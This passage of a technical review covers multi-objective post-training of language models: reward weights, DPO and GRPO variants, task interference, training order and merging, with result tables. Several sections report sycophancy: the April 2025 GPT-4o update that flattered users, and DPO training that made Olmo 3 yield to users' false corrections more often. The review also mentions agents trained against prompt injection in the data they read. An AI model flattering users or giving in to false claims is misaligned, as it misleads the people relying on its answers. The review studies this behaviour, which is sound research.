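- On XSum, a summarisation dataset, the share of the reference summary that the model covered fell from 0.241 to 0.054 as summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4.

Lu and Jiang's explanation is that the law describes a single update and not a whole training run. This can only be part of the explanation, because the gains would add up if the covariance were positive at every step and every step were small enough. Real updates are larger than the law assumes, and they change parameters that all prompts share. The covariances also come from training prompts, while the scores come from test prompts.

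Averaging over the whole run can also hide changes during training. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the covariance for accuracy was about six times as large while accuracy was rising as it was afterwards, so a high average may mostly reflect the early part of training.

### Why some models are spared

The same training harms some models and not others. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, most of the nine methods that Lu and Jiang compared improved accuracy, clarity and conciseness together. Size doesn't explain the difference, because results also varied among the larger models, which they trained with either fixed or changing weights. Maths accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.38 for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.74 to 0.51 for Ministral 8B, but Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on MATH-500.

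Lu and Jiang's account rests on a condition from optimisation theory, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. If $V$ is the expected total score and $V^*$ is its best possible value, the condition is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\nabla V\|^2 \ge \mu\,(V^* - V) \quad\text{with } \mu > 0.$$

The left side measures the size of the gradient, and the right side measures how far the model is from the best total. When the condition holds, the gradient can be zero only at the best total, so training can't stall before reaching it. If $\mu$ is zero or negative, the inequality doesn't rule out stalling, and training may get stuck with answers that do well only on the easy objectives.

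Lu and Jiang prove that $\mu$ is larger if the model already gives the best answer with high probability and if that answer has a high total. It is also larger if the gradients from the answer's individual tokens reinforce one another instead of cancelling out. The first condition resembles the three-answer example, where a rare best answer took about four times as long to overtake the short one.

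This explanation of why Qwen3 did better is still a hypothesis. Some of the quantities in $\mu$ take too much compute to calculate for a modern language model, and a training method that Lu and Jiang based on a rough approximation didn't produce the gains they wanted. Even a large $\mu$ would guarantee only a good weighted sum, which can still rise while one objective falls.

Answer length is a simpler clue. After training, Qwen3-8B-Base still wrote about 650 tokens per answer, while the four other models of similar size wrote about 100. Lu and Jiang did not test whether longer answers would have protected accuracy in the other four.

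### Uneven gains in DPO

DPO doesn't maximise a sum of rewards, so compensation works differently. Write $m = \beta h(y_w) - \beta h(y_l)$ for the margin by which the model prefers the winner of a pair. The gradient of the loss on that pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5 at a margin of zero, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.02 at a margin of 4, so a pair contributes less to the gradient as the model learns to rank it correctly. Every margin starts at zero, so the gradients are not weak at the start, even for a strong model. They weaken soonest for objectives whose preferred responses are easy to recognise.

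Once a pair's margin is large, its loss has little room to fall, which limits how much gains on an easy objective can offset harm to a hard one. A pair with a margin of 2 can reduce the loss by only another 0.13, while pushing a new pair's margin from 0 to −1 adds 0.62. In a weighted sum of rewards, by contrast, a gain of 0.1 counts the same however high the score already is.

Objectives can still cancel each other out. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness rank the same two answers in opposite order, and each ranking has its own DPO loss. If the weights add up to 1, the combined loss is lowest when $\sigma(m)$ equals the weight on helpfulness, where $m$ is the DPO margin in favour of the more helpful answer. With equal weights, that margin is zero, so the pair doesn't train the model to favour either answer.

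Many datasets instead add up each answer's scores and form a single pair from the totals. Suppose one answer scores 5 for helpfulness and 3 for truthfulness, and another scores 3 and 4. The first wins 8 to 7, so DPO trains the model to prefer the less truthful answer. The label is the same as if the winner had been better on both. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) describes this loss of information as a structural limit of training on pairs.

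Recent reports show uneven results for models that were already good. *Olmo 3* gives scores before and after DPO for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. *RoadMapper* (2026) applied DPO to Qwen3-32B to improve its plans for solving research problems, then tested its other skills. Liu and colleagues tested an older model, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B.

| Model | Test | Before DPO | After DPO |
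|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | AlpacaEval (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 |
| | PopQA (factual questions) | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| | HumanEvalPlus (coding) | 90.0 | 91.6 |
| | Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| | IFEval (instruction following) | 83.9 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | LiveBench (reasoning) | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| | MBPP (coding) | 69.6 | 71.9 |
| | MATH-500 (maths) | 88.4 | 87.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | BBH (reasoning) | 49.3 | 50.1 |
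| | IFEval (instruction following) | 50.7 | 48.9 |
| | MATH (maths) | 26.9 | 25.8 |

The objectives here are separate tasks with their own prompts, not several scores on one answer. Room for improvement explains at most part of the pattern. Olmo's coding gain of 1.6 points is larger than it looks, because it removed 16% of the remaining errors. But safety had 35 points left to gain and barely changed. Some of the losses may be due to chance. The fall on MATH-500, for instance, was three problems out of 500.

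A model's earlier training matters too. When Liu and colleagues applied DPO to a Llama 3 8B model that had received only light supervised fine-tuning, scores rose on five of six benchmarks and the average rose from 31.9 to 33.9. With the instruction-tuned version, scores rose on three benchmarks and fell on three, and the average fell from 38.6 to 38.2. The two runs used different answers in their preference pairs, so the starting model may not be the only cause of the difference.

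The choice of preference data also changes which skills improve. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares several DPO datasets on a one-billion-parameter model. A general mixture called TuluDPO raised the model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 38.1 to 43.6, while a dataset of coding preferences raised it only to 38.4 and slightly lowered the TruthfulQA score. Effects can differ even between two mathematics benchmarks. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) reports that DPO clearly improved a Llama 3.1 8B model's results on MATH but slightly lowered them on GSM8K.

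### Objectives that nobody scored

Preference pairs can also teach a quality that nobody meant to reward. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) required the winning answer in each pair to be longer than the losing one. DPO then raised the model's score on the general knowledge test MMLU by 15.93 points, while scores on four other benchmarks changed by between −2.30 and +0.50. But the length rule taught the model to ignore the test prompt's instruction to give only the letter of the correct option, and the share of answers that complied fell from 70% to 10%.

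*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) reports a less visible case in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. After the model answered a factual question correctly, a simulated user insisted that the answer was wrong. The model gave in 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

Almost nothing in the preference data resembled such a conversation. But in about half of the pairs, the preferred response came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model is better, but it also gives in to users 22.5 times as often. Training on only these pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses cut it to 0.6%. Blank and colleagues repeated the training with 15 pairs of teacher models, and the difference in sycophancy between the two teachers explained about three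 quarters of the variation in the results. Deleting suspicious examples had little effect because the signal was spread thinly across the dataset.

Safety may decline in the same model family. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* that DPO increased the share of unsafe answers in both the ordinary and reasoning versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

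### GPT-4o in April 2025

A similar problem appeared on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training with several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Among other changes, it also altered memory and used more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post from the same week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

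The two-answer example suggests how a modest change in weights could have such a large effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and user ratings score the flattering one 0.3 higher. The candid answer wins if user ratings have less than 40% of the weight, and the flattering one wins if they have more. These numbers are invented because OpenAI didn't publish its weights. It also didn't publish a test that removed one change at a time, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

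OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the positive user results.

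## Why some tasks gain and others stall when trained together

Tasks with separate prompts can still harm one another through the parameters they share, even though the covariance law predicts no harm. Suppose $K$ tasks supply equal shares of each batch, $g_k$ is the gradient of task $k$'s score, and training takes a small step of size $\eta$ along the average gradient. Task $i$'s score then changes by roughly

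$$\Delta J_i \approx \frac{\eta}{K}\Big(\|g_i\|^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} g_i \cdot g_j\Big).$$

The first term is the gain from the task's own prompts, which grows with the square of the length of the task's gradient, $g_i$. The second is the effect of the other tasks, which is positive if their gradients point in similar directions to $g_i$ and negative if they point against it.

### Large gradients without large gains

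In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. One experiment combined programming problems, competition maths (MATH), financial questions about tables (FinQA) and a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic (Countdown). Another combined three sets of maths problems, from basic arithmetic to hard competition questions. Every task had the same chance of being sampled and the same reward rule, so neither dataset size nor reward scale could cause differences between tasks.

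In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the squared length of the gradient was up to 15 times as large for code as for MATH, and up to 33 times as large for arithmetic as for the harder maths sets. The arithmetic gradient was therefore up to 5.7 times as long, as if arithmetic were trained with a learning rate up to 5.7 times that of the harder sets. Noise inflates the squared length of a gradient, so Wu and colleagues removed this bias by splitting each batch in two and multiplying the gradients of the halves. To save compute, they measured only the model's last attention block.

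An imbalance of this size can make the task with the smaller gradient worse, even when the two tasks conflict only mildly. Suppose the gradients have lengths 1 and 5.7, and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.2, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction). The weaker task's gradient adds 1 to that task's progress, but the stronger task's gradient subtracts 1.14, so the weaker task gets worse. The stronger task also loses 1.14, but its own gradient adds about 32.

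The imbalance matters because the tasks with large gradients are not the ones with the most to gain. Wu and colleagues measured gains by comparing the average training reward shortly before and after a given step. Code had some of the lowest gains of the four tasks, and arithmetic had the lowest of the three maths sets in the second half of training.

Their explanation is that gradient size also depends on how steep a task's loss is. For a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}ad^2$, where $d$ is the distance from the best parameters and $a$ sets the steepness, the squared gradient is $a^2d^2$, which is $2a$ times the remaining loss. If two tasks have the same remaining loss but one is 15 times steeper, its squared gradient is 15 times larger. It is unknown why code or arithmetic would be steeper. Advantages, rewards and the lengths of prompts and answers didn't explain the differences between tasks.

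Wu and colleagues also tried sampling tasks more often when their gradients were larger, while giving each task at least a 10% share. The 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy was 61.97 with equal sampling and 60.48 with this rule. Its code score rose by 1.5 points, but its Countdown score fell from 59 to 53. Across three models and two sets of tasks, the average was lower than with equal sampling in five of six comparisons.

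The drop of 1.5 points could be chance, because the Llama model's average fell by 2.9 points even under a milder version of the rule that sampled the tasks almost equally. The test also shows only that favouring large gradients doesn't help. Wu and colleagues did not equalise the gradients or train each task alone, so they did not measure how much the other tasks lost to the imbalance.

DPO can produce the same imbalance. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) applied DPO to models that both understand and generate images, and found that the gradient for generation was far larger than the one for understanding.

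### Prompts that give no gradient

In GRPO, a prompt contributes nothing to training if all its sampled answers get the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. With yes-or-no rewards, a model that solves a prompt with probability $p$ gets $G$ identical rewards with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

Consider a batch of ten maths prompts and ten coding prompts, with eight answers to each. The developers want the two tasks to count equally, but the model is much worse at coding:

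| | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the batch | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that an answer is right | 50% | 5% |
| Chance that all eight rewards are the same | 0.8% | 66% |
| Expected number of prompts with a gradient | 9.9 | 3.4 |
| Share of the prompts with a gradient | 75% | 25% |

Coding makes up half the prompts but only a quarter of those that affect training. For coding and maths to supply equal numbers of prompts that affect training, the mix would need about three coding prompts for every maths prompt. Sampling more answers per prompt also helps. At a 5% success rate, the share of prompts that produce a gradient rises from 19% with four answers to 34% with eight and 56% with sixteen.

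A 95% success rate would give the same figures as 5%, but losing the gradient matters less for a task the model nearly always solves, because it has little left to learn. A task it nearly always fails has the most room for improvement and may stall without that gradient. The share of prompts without a gradient also rises as the model masters more of them, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026).

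DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these prompts and samples new ones until the batch is full. This avoids wasting places in the batch but doesn't restore the balance between tasks. In the example, about three quarters of the refilled batch would still be maths. Ramesh and colleagues found that the share of prompts without a gradient varied substantially between tasks, so they enforce the intended ratio of tasks after discarding these prompts.

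The type of reward matters too. *GoLongRL* (2026) shows that, unless training rescales the rewards, a task's gradient grows with the variance of rewards among answers to the same prompt. It concludes that tasks with graded scores can dominate tasks with yes-or-no scores. This holds if all eight answers to most prompts in the yes-or-no task get the same reward, since graded scores rarely tie exactly. It doesn't hold in general, because among scores between 0 and 1 with a given mean, yes-or-no scores have the highest possible variance.

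Prompts that give no gradient can't fully explain Wu and colleagues' results. The 7-billion-parameter model ended at 99.2% accuracy on arithmetic, so most arithmetic prompts probably gave no gradient late in training, but arithmetic still had the largest gradient of the three maths sets.

### Training one task after another

Developers can also train the tasks in sequence, so that they never compete within a batch. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, tested this on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with maths and general chat. A program checked the maths answers, and a reward model scored the chat. The model trained on each task's prompts twice. The chat score averages three benchmarks, one of which runs from −100 to 100, so it isn't a percentage.

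| Training | Maths | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Maths only | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Maths, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Chat, then maths | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Both in every batch | 58.9 | 38.0 |

Forgetting occurred when training on maths after chat lowered the chat score from 47.9 to 41.0. When chat training came second, the chat score reached only 38.3, compared with 47.9 when it came first. Cai and colleagues call this second effect rigidity.

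Both effects were much weaker for maths. Later chat training lowered the maths score by 1.3 points, and training on chat first left it 0.9 points lower than training on maths alone. Even the 0.9-point difference is doubtful, because it came entirely from AIME, a competition with 30 problems. The model trained on chat first got 13 of 120 sampled AIME answers right, compared with 18 for the maths-only model, but it did better on the other two maths benchmarks.

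Cai and colleagues use entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, to explain rigidity. Maths training usually lowered entropy and chat training raised it. When entropy is low, the model samples less varied answers, so later training has fewer alternatives to reward. This explanation fits the measurements, but they did not test it by changing entropy alone.

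The longer a model trains on a later task, the more it forgets of the earlier one. After four passes over the chat data, the chat score was 50.7. Then training on maths reduced it to 47.2 after two passes and 40.3 after four, and the four passes improved maths no more than two did.

Llama 3.1 8B behaved differently. Training on maths after chat lowered its chat score from 29.2 to −0.1, far worse forgetting than Qwen showed. But training on chat after maths raised the score to 31.0, slightly higher than chat training alone, so there was no sign of rigidity.

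Training order mattered even more when instruction following was added as a third stage. Qwen ended with a maths score of 59.9 when trained on chat, then maths, then instruction following, but 0.9 when maths came before chat. The near-zero score may reflect a lost answer format more than lost mathematical skill. In related runs, maths scores fell sharply during later chat training unless the maths reward had also required a strict format.

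Order also matters among tasks with more similar answers. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training on maths and then science gave 83% accuracy in maths and 41% in science. The reverse order gave 77% in maths and 25% in science. Mixing the tasks doesn't entirely remove this problem, because the model still trains on one mixed batch after another. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) argues that most balancing methods overlook interference between consecutive updates.

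### Evidence that tasks help one another

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about mixing. Its experiments began with supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million examples, followed by reinforcement learning in maths, coding, science, instruction following and the use of software tools. Five models each trained on one domain for 400 steps, and a sixth trained on all five together for 1,000 steps.

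| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on that domain only | Trained on all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 51.3 | 70.4 | 73.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (coding) | 52.0 | 58.9 | 56.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.7 | 53.8 | 53.6 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 38.4 | 59.5 | 61.2 |
| BFCL v3 (tool use) | 50.1 | 59.1 | 60.7 |

The mixed model beat the specialist on six of the nine benchmarks tested: the three shown here for maths, instruction following and tool use, and three of the four not shown. It did so with about half as many prompts per domain, since 1,000 steps shared among five domains average 200 each. Both coding scores were about two points lower than the specialist's, which could be due to interference from the other domains or to less training on code.

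Some of the benefit comes from transfer, where training on one domain improves another. Maths training raised the science score to 58.5, higher than science training did. Instruction-following training raised the AIME 2025 maths score by nine points. Transfer can also be one-way, as training on any one of the other four domains alone did not improve tool use.

The mixed model and the maths specialist differed more on individual AIME problems than in average accuracy. The mixed model's accuracy was 21 to 50 points higher on four of the 30 problems and more than 20 points lower on two. Without those four problems, the specialist would have had the higher average.

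*Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured transfer among six domains: maths, coding, logic, program simulation, tables and science. Training on tables improved program simulation by 14.6 points, while training on maths improved it by only 5.0. Training on all six domains, sampled equally, beat training on any single domain, even on that domain's own benchmarks.

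This comparison favours mixing because each single-domain run used 1,000 prompts, while the mixed pool had 1,000 from each domain. Part of the advantage may come from more training. Still, the result shows that adding five domains didn't cancel out what the model learned from the first. Yang and colleagues also found that the gradients for maths and coding had low, often negative, cosine similarity with those for the other domains. Both still improved when training favoured the other domains, so negative similarity doesn't reliably predict that performance on a task will drop.

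*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) suggests why interference might be small in reinforcement learning. The advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero, so whatever the sampled answers have in common cancels out of the gradient. Only the differences between answers remain, and these have little in common across tasks. The gradients of two tasks are therefore almost at right angles, which makes the second term in the formula at the start of this section close to zero. Supervised fine-tuning has no such cancellation, because the model imitates the entire answer. The frequent gradient conflicts reported by Cai and colleagues don't necessarily contradict this account, since cosines that vary around zero are negative about half the time.

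### Why the results disagree

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OMNI-THINKER*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on coding, maths, general questions and creative writing. Mixing the tasks produced lower scores than single-task training on all but writing, and the maths score ended slightly below where it started.

| Study | Starting model | Tasks | Mixed training | Mixed compared with single-task training |
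|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, base | Maths, chat | About 480 steps of 64 prompts, 8 answers each | Lower on both |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | Coding, maths, questions, writing | One pass over all prompts | Lower on three of four tasks |
| *To Mix or To Merge* | Qwen3-4B, after heavy fine-tuning | Maths, coding, science, instructions, tool use | 1,000 steps of 128 prompts, 16 answers each | Higher on six of nine benchmarks |
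| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, base, and Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | Maths, coding, logic, simulation, tables, science | Two passes over 6,000 prompts, 4 answers each | Higher in all six domains |

Training length doesn't explain the pattern, because the longest run had little interference. The starting model doesn't explain it either. Li and colleagues started from a fine-tuned model and saw losses, while Yang and colleagues started from a base model and saw none. Heavy fine-tuning may still have helped in *To Mix or To Merge*, because it taught the model every answer format in advance. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so these experiments provide little evidence about the effect of model size.

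The choice of tasks fits the results better. Both experiments in which performance fell on some tasks included an open-ended task, chat or writing, that a model judged. The other two used only tasks with checkable answers, which probably reward similar habits of careful reasoning. Chat and writing call for a different style and push entropy in the opposite direction. Reward model scores also rarely tie, so nearly every chat prompt gives a gradient, while many maths prompts give none because all the sampled answers get the same score. None of these experiments repeated the training without the open-ended task, so this explanation is untested.

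Chance and the choice of benchmark also affect the results. In Cai and colleagues' mixed run, the low chat score came almost entirely from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, where the model scored 26.2, compared with 57.2 for the chat-only model. On another benchmark, it did slightly better than the chat-only model. When they added instruction following to the mixture, the chat score rose from 38.0 to 49.3, above the chat-only result, so the original loss wasn't caused by a fixed conflict between maths and chat.

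### Mixing, sequencing or merging

Mixing used the least compute in *To Mix or To Merge*. The joint run took about 10,000 GPU hours, compared with about 17,200 for training five specialists and combining them. Their average scores were almost equal, at 61.2 and 61.6. When both methods used a similar number of training steps, mixing led by 4.15 points. Changing the proportions of the mixture gives developers only partial control over the results. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, a mixture with 90% maths still did worse on maths than training on maths alone.

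Training on tasks one after another can work better than mixing them if the order is right. Li and colleagues trained on each task separately, measured how much this helped or harmed the others, and used the results to choose an order: coding, maths, general questions, then writing. The final model beat mixed training on all four tasks, with 60.4 against 54.8 in maths and 52.2 against 48.8 on general questions. In a poor order, the score on general questions ended as low as 36.3, below the 41.5 before training. The method needs an extra training run for each task. They also used test data to measure the effects between tasks, which gave their chosen order some advantage.

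There is no dependable rule for ordering tasks when training on them in sequence. Cai and colleagues recommend starting with tasks that keep entropy high, such as chat, while Li and colleagues put writing last. Both cite the observation that maths lowers entropy and open-ended tasks raise it. But in Cai and colleagues' own Llama results, ending with chat gave an overall average of 27.9, compared with 21.5 for the reverse order. Developers who train in sequence therefore need to retest earlier tasks after each stage.

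Merging means training a specialist for each task and then combining them. It suits developers who already have the specialists, but the results depend on the method of combining them. Averaging the parameters of five specialists keeps only a fifth of each one's changes, except where those changes overlap. In *To Mix or To Merge*, averaging gave a mean score of 53.7, while TIES-Merging, which drops small changes and resolves disagreements about their direction, gave 61.0. Distillation, in which the specialists act as teachers and correct a single model's own answers, gave the 61.6 mentioned above. TIES-Merging was less successful for Li and colleagues, whose merged model scored 67.5 on creative writing, down from 74.2 before any training.

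Merging may also preserve abilities that the training rewards don't measure. *To Mix or To Merge* tested whether models could judge if their own reasoning was good enough to support a correct answer. The score was 83.3 before reinforcement learning, 82.3 after merging the parameters and 58.1 after mixed training. The test counted any reply without a readable verdict as a negative judgement, so some of the drop after mixed training may come from replies in the wrong format.

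## Adjusting reward weights and scales

The simplest way to favour an objective is to give it a larger weight before training and keep that weight fixed. In RLHF the weights multiply the rewards. DPO has no explicit rewards to multiply, so *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) puts the weights into the loss. Its method, MODPO, trains on preference pairs for one objective and uses reward models for the others.

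Suppose the pairs rank answers for helpfulness, which has weight $w$, and a reward model $r$ scores harmlessness, which has weight $1-w$. The loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\tfrac{1}{w}\big[\beta h(y_w) - \beta h(y_l) - (1-w)\,(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))\big]\Big)\Big].$$

In a model that maximises the weighted sum, $\beta h$ equals that sum plus a term that is the same for both answers, so the term cancels when one answer's $\beta h$ is subtracted from the other's. Subtracting the harmlessness part of this difference and dividing by $w$ leaves the difference in helpfulness, which the loss fits to the pairs.

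Suppose judges prefer one answer for helpfulness 73% of the time, which corresponds to a one-point difference in reward, but the reward model scores that answer two points lower for harmlessness. With equal weights, the loss is lowest when the gap in $\beta h$ is $0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 2 = -0.5$, so training favours the other, safer answer. Two ordinary DPO losses with equal weights would cancel out when the two objectives rank the answers in opposite orders, because each pair records only which answer won, not by how much.

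MODPO needs a reward model for every objective except one, and a separate training run for every set of weights. Zhou and colleagues report that it matched or beat RLHF with weighted rewards while using about a third of the compute. In theory, both methods have the same best solution, so MODPO takes less compute but still has the weaknesses of a weighted sum.

### Why equal weights do not give equal influence

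GRPO compares each answer's total reward with the group's mean, so a reward that varies widely between answers has more influence than one that varies little, even if both have the same weight. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four answers and three rewards, where the variance of one reward makes up 91% of the variance of the total.

A small weight can also have a large effect. Suppose every attempt at a problem fails, so the main reward is the same for all answers, and a small extra reward $s_i$ has weight $\lambda$. The advantage is then

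$$A_i = \frac{\lambda s_i - \lambda \bar{s}}{\lambda\,\text{std}(s)} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\text{std}(s)}.$$

When every answer to a prompt gets the same main reward, the weight on an extra reward cancels out. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves this for language model agents and shows that the effect disappears only when the extra reward is also the same for every answer. In the earlier coding example, all eight answers were wrong on about two thirds of the prompts. If developers added a brevity reward with a weight of 0.05, those prompts would still train the model at full strength to be brief.

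When tasks are separate, each prompt has only one reward, so normalization in standard GRPO cancels that reward's weight. Doubling the coding reward, for example, leaves the advantages unchanged. To favour coding, developers have to multiply the advantages themselves or include more coding prompts.

GRPO can also hide the difference between winning on one reward and winning on two. Take two answers and two yes-or-no rewards with equal weights. If the first answer earns neither reward and the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the second answer earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, but the standard deviation doubles as well, and the advantages are again −0.71 and +0.71. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$. Dividing by $G$ gives −1 and +1 in both cases.)

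### Two ways to change the normalisation

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalise each reward within the group before adding them up:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}.$$

A reward that is the same for all answers adds nothing to their advantages. A second normalisation across the whole batch keeps the advantages from growing as developers add more rewards.

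CorrGRPO keeps the total reward $R_i$ and changes what GRPO divides it by. The variance of a total is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts, so rewards on large scales dominate it. Hu and colleagues replace each covariance with a correlation $\rho_{lm}$, which doesn't depend on scale:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\sqrt{\sum_l \sum_m \rho_{lm}}}.$$

The two methods solve different problems, as the case of two answers shows. The GDPO figures leave out the batch step.

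| What the better answer wins | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, weight 1 | ±0.71 | ±0.71 | ±0.50 |
| Two rewards, weight 1 each | ±0.71 | ±1.41 | ±0.50 |
| One reward, weight 0.05 | ±0.71 | ±0.04 | ±0.03 |

GDPO and CorrGRPO both keep a small weight small, but only GDPO gives more credit for doing well on both rewards. CorrGRPO ranks the answers within a group as GRPO does and changes only how strongly each group affects training. In CorrGRPO, if two rewards of different sizes are exactly opposed within a group, their correlations add up to zero, and only a small constant in the denominator keeps the advantages finite.

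GDPO doesn't remove every tie either. If three answers score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, their totals are equal, and with equal weights the two normalised rewards cancel exactly. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO can separate these answers, but their own formula shows that it can't when the weights are equal.

### What the new normalisations achieve

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation also distinguishes total rewards of 1 and 2, but it gave 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted answers.

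They also trained three models on maths problems, with rewards for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens. GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and higher accuracy in ten. But on the AIME competition, all three models ended below their accuracy before training. The results for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model show the trade-off:

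| Training | AIME accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only for correct answers | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only for correct answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Lowering the weight on length did not reliably recover accuracy. Reducing it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 points, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. This fits the earlier two-answer example, in which the effect of changing a weight was more abrupt than gradual.

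Redefining the reward worked better. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, GDPO raised accuracy above its starting value on all five maths benchmarks. The covariance law suggests why. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and $l$ be 1 for a short one. The new length reward is $cl$, and its covariance with correctness is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(c, cl) = \mathbb{E}[cl]\,(1 - \mathbb{E}[c]) \ge 0.$$

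A model can no longer earn the length reward with short wrong answers, so to a first approximation this reward can't lower accuracy. Making one reward conditional on another could also help wherever one objective is worthless without the other.

GDPO's normalisation has also worked outside text-only tasks. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) applies it to image captioning, with graded rewards for correctness, coverage and language quality, and reports better results than with ordinary GRPO.

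Hu and colleagues tested CorrGRPO on code generation with seven rewards, including ones for passing all tests and for running fast. CorrGRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average pass rate on four benchmarks from 47.6% to 51.5%, compared with 48.9% for GDPO and 47.3% for GRPO. It also had the highest average at the three smaller model sizes. However, some objectives did not improve. At 7 billion parameters, the share of programs that ran without errors stayed at 80.7% with CorrGRPO, while GRPO raised it to 85.5%.

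The effect on balance is clearer in the experiment with agents, which had to complete a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. On a benchmark not used in training, a 7-billion-parameter model completed 64.8% of attack-free tasks before training, 30.0% after GRPO and 59.8% after CorrGRPO. GRPO improved security but made the model much less useful, and CorrGRPO avoided most of that loss. These experiments did not include GDPO, so they don't show whether its normalisation handles this conflict better than CorrGRPO's.

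### Reducing the weight of nearly satisfied objectives

Normalising each reward separately, as GDPO does, can give too much influence to an objective that the model already satisfies. Suppose a model samples 16 answers, of which eight are correct and 15 are short enough. The one long answer is correct. GDPO gives it +0.97 for correctness but −3.75 for length, because a rare failure is many standard deviations from the mean. Its total is −2.78, compared with −0.72 for a short wrong answer, so training discourages the long correct answer almost four times as strongly as a short wrong one.

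Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, address this with a method called SA-MRPO, which multiplies each objective's weight by a measure of its headroom:

$$\tilde{w}_k = w_k\,(1 - s_k)^\gamma.$$

Here $s_k$ is the batch's average reward as a fraction of the possible range, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. If the whole batch looks like the example and $\gamma = 0.75$, the multiplier is 0.59 for correctness and 0.125 for length. The long correct answer now has a total of +0.11, so training makes it slightly more likely.

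One study trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model with rewards for correctness and length. The length reward began to fall at 1,024 tokens and reached zero at 2,048. The methods compared included SAW, which sets weights based on how much each reward varies. The reported average covers four maths benchmarks.

| Method | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Average | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
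| Before training | 50.0 | 60.0 | 47.8 | 2,212 |
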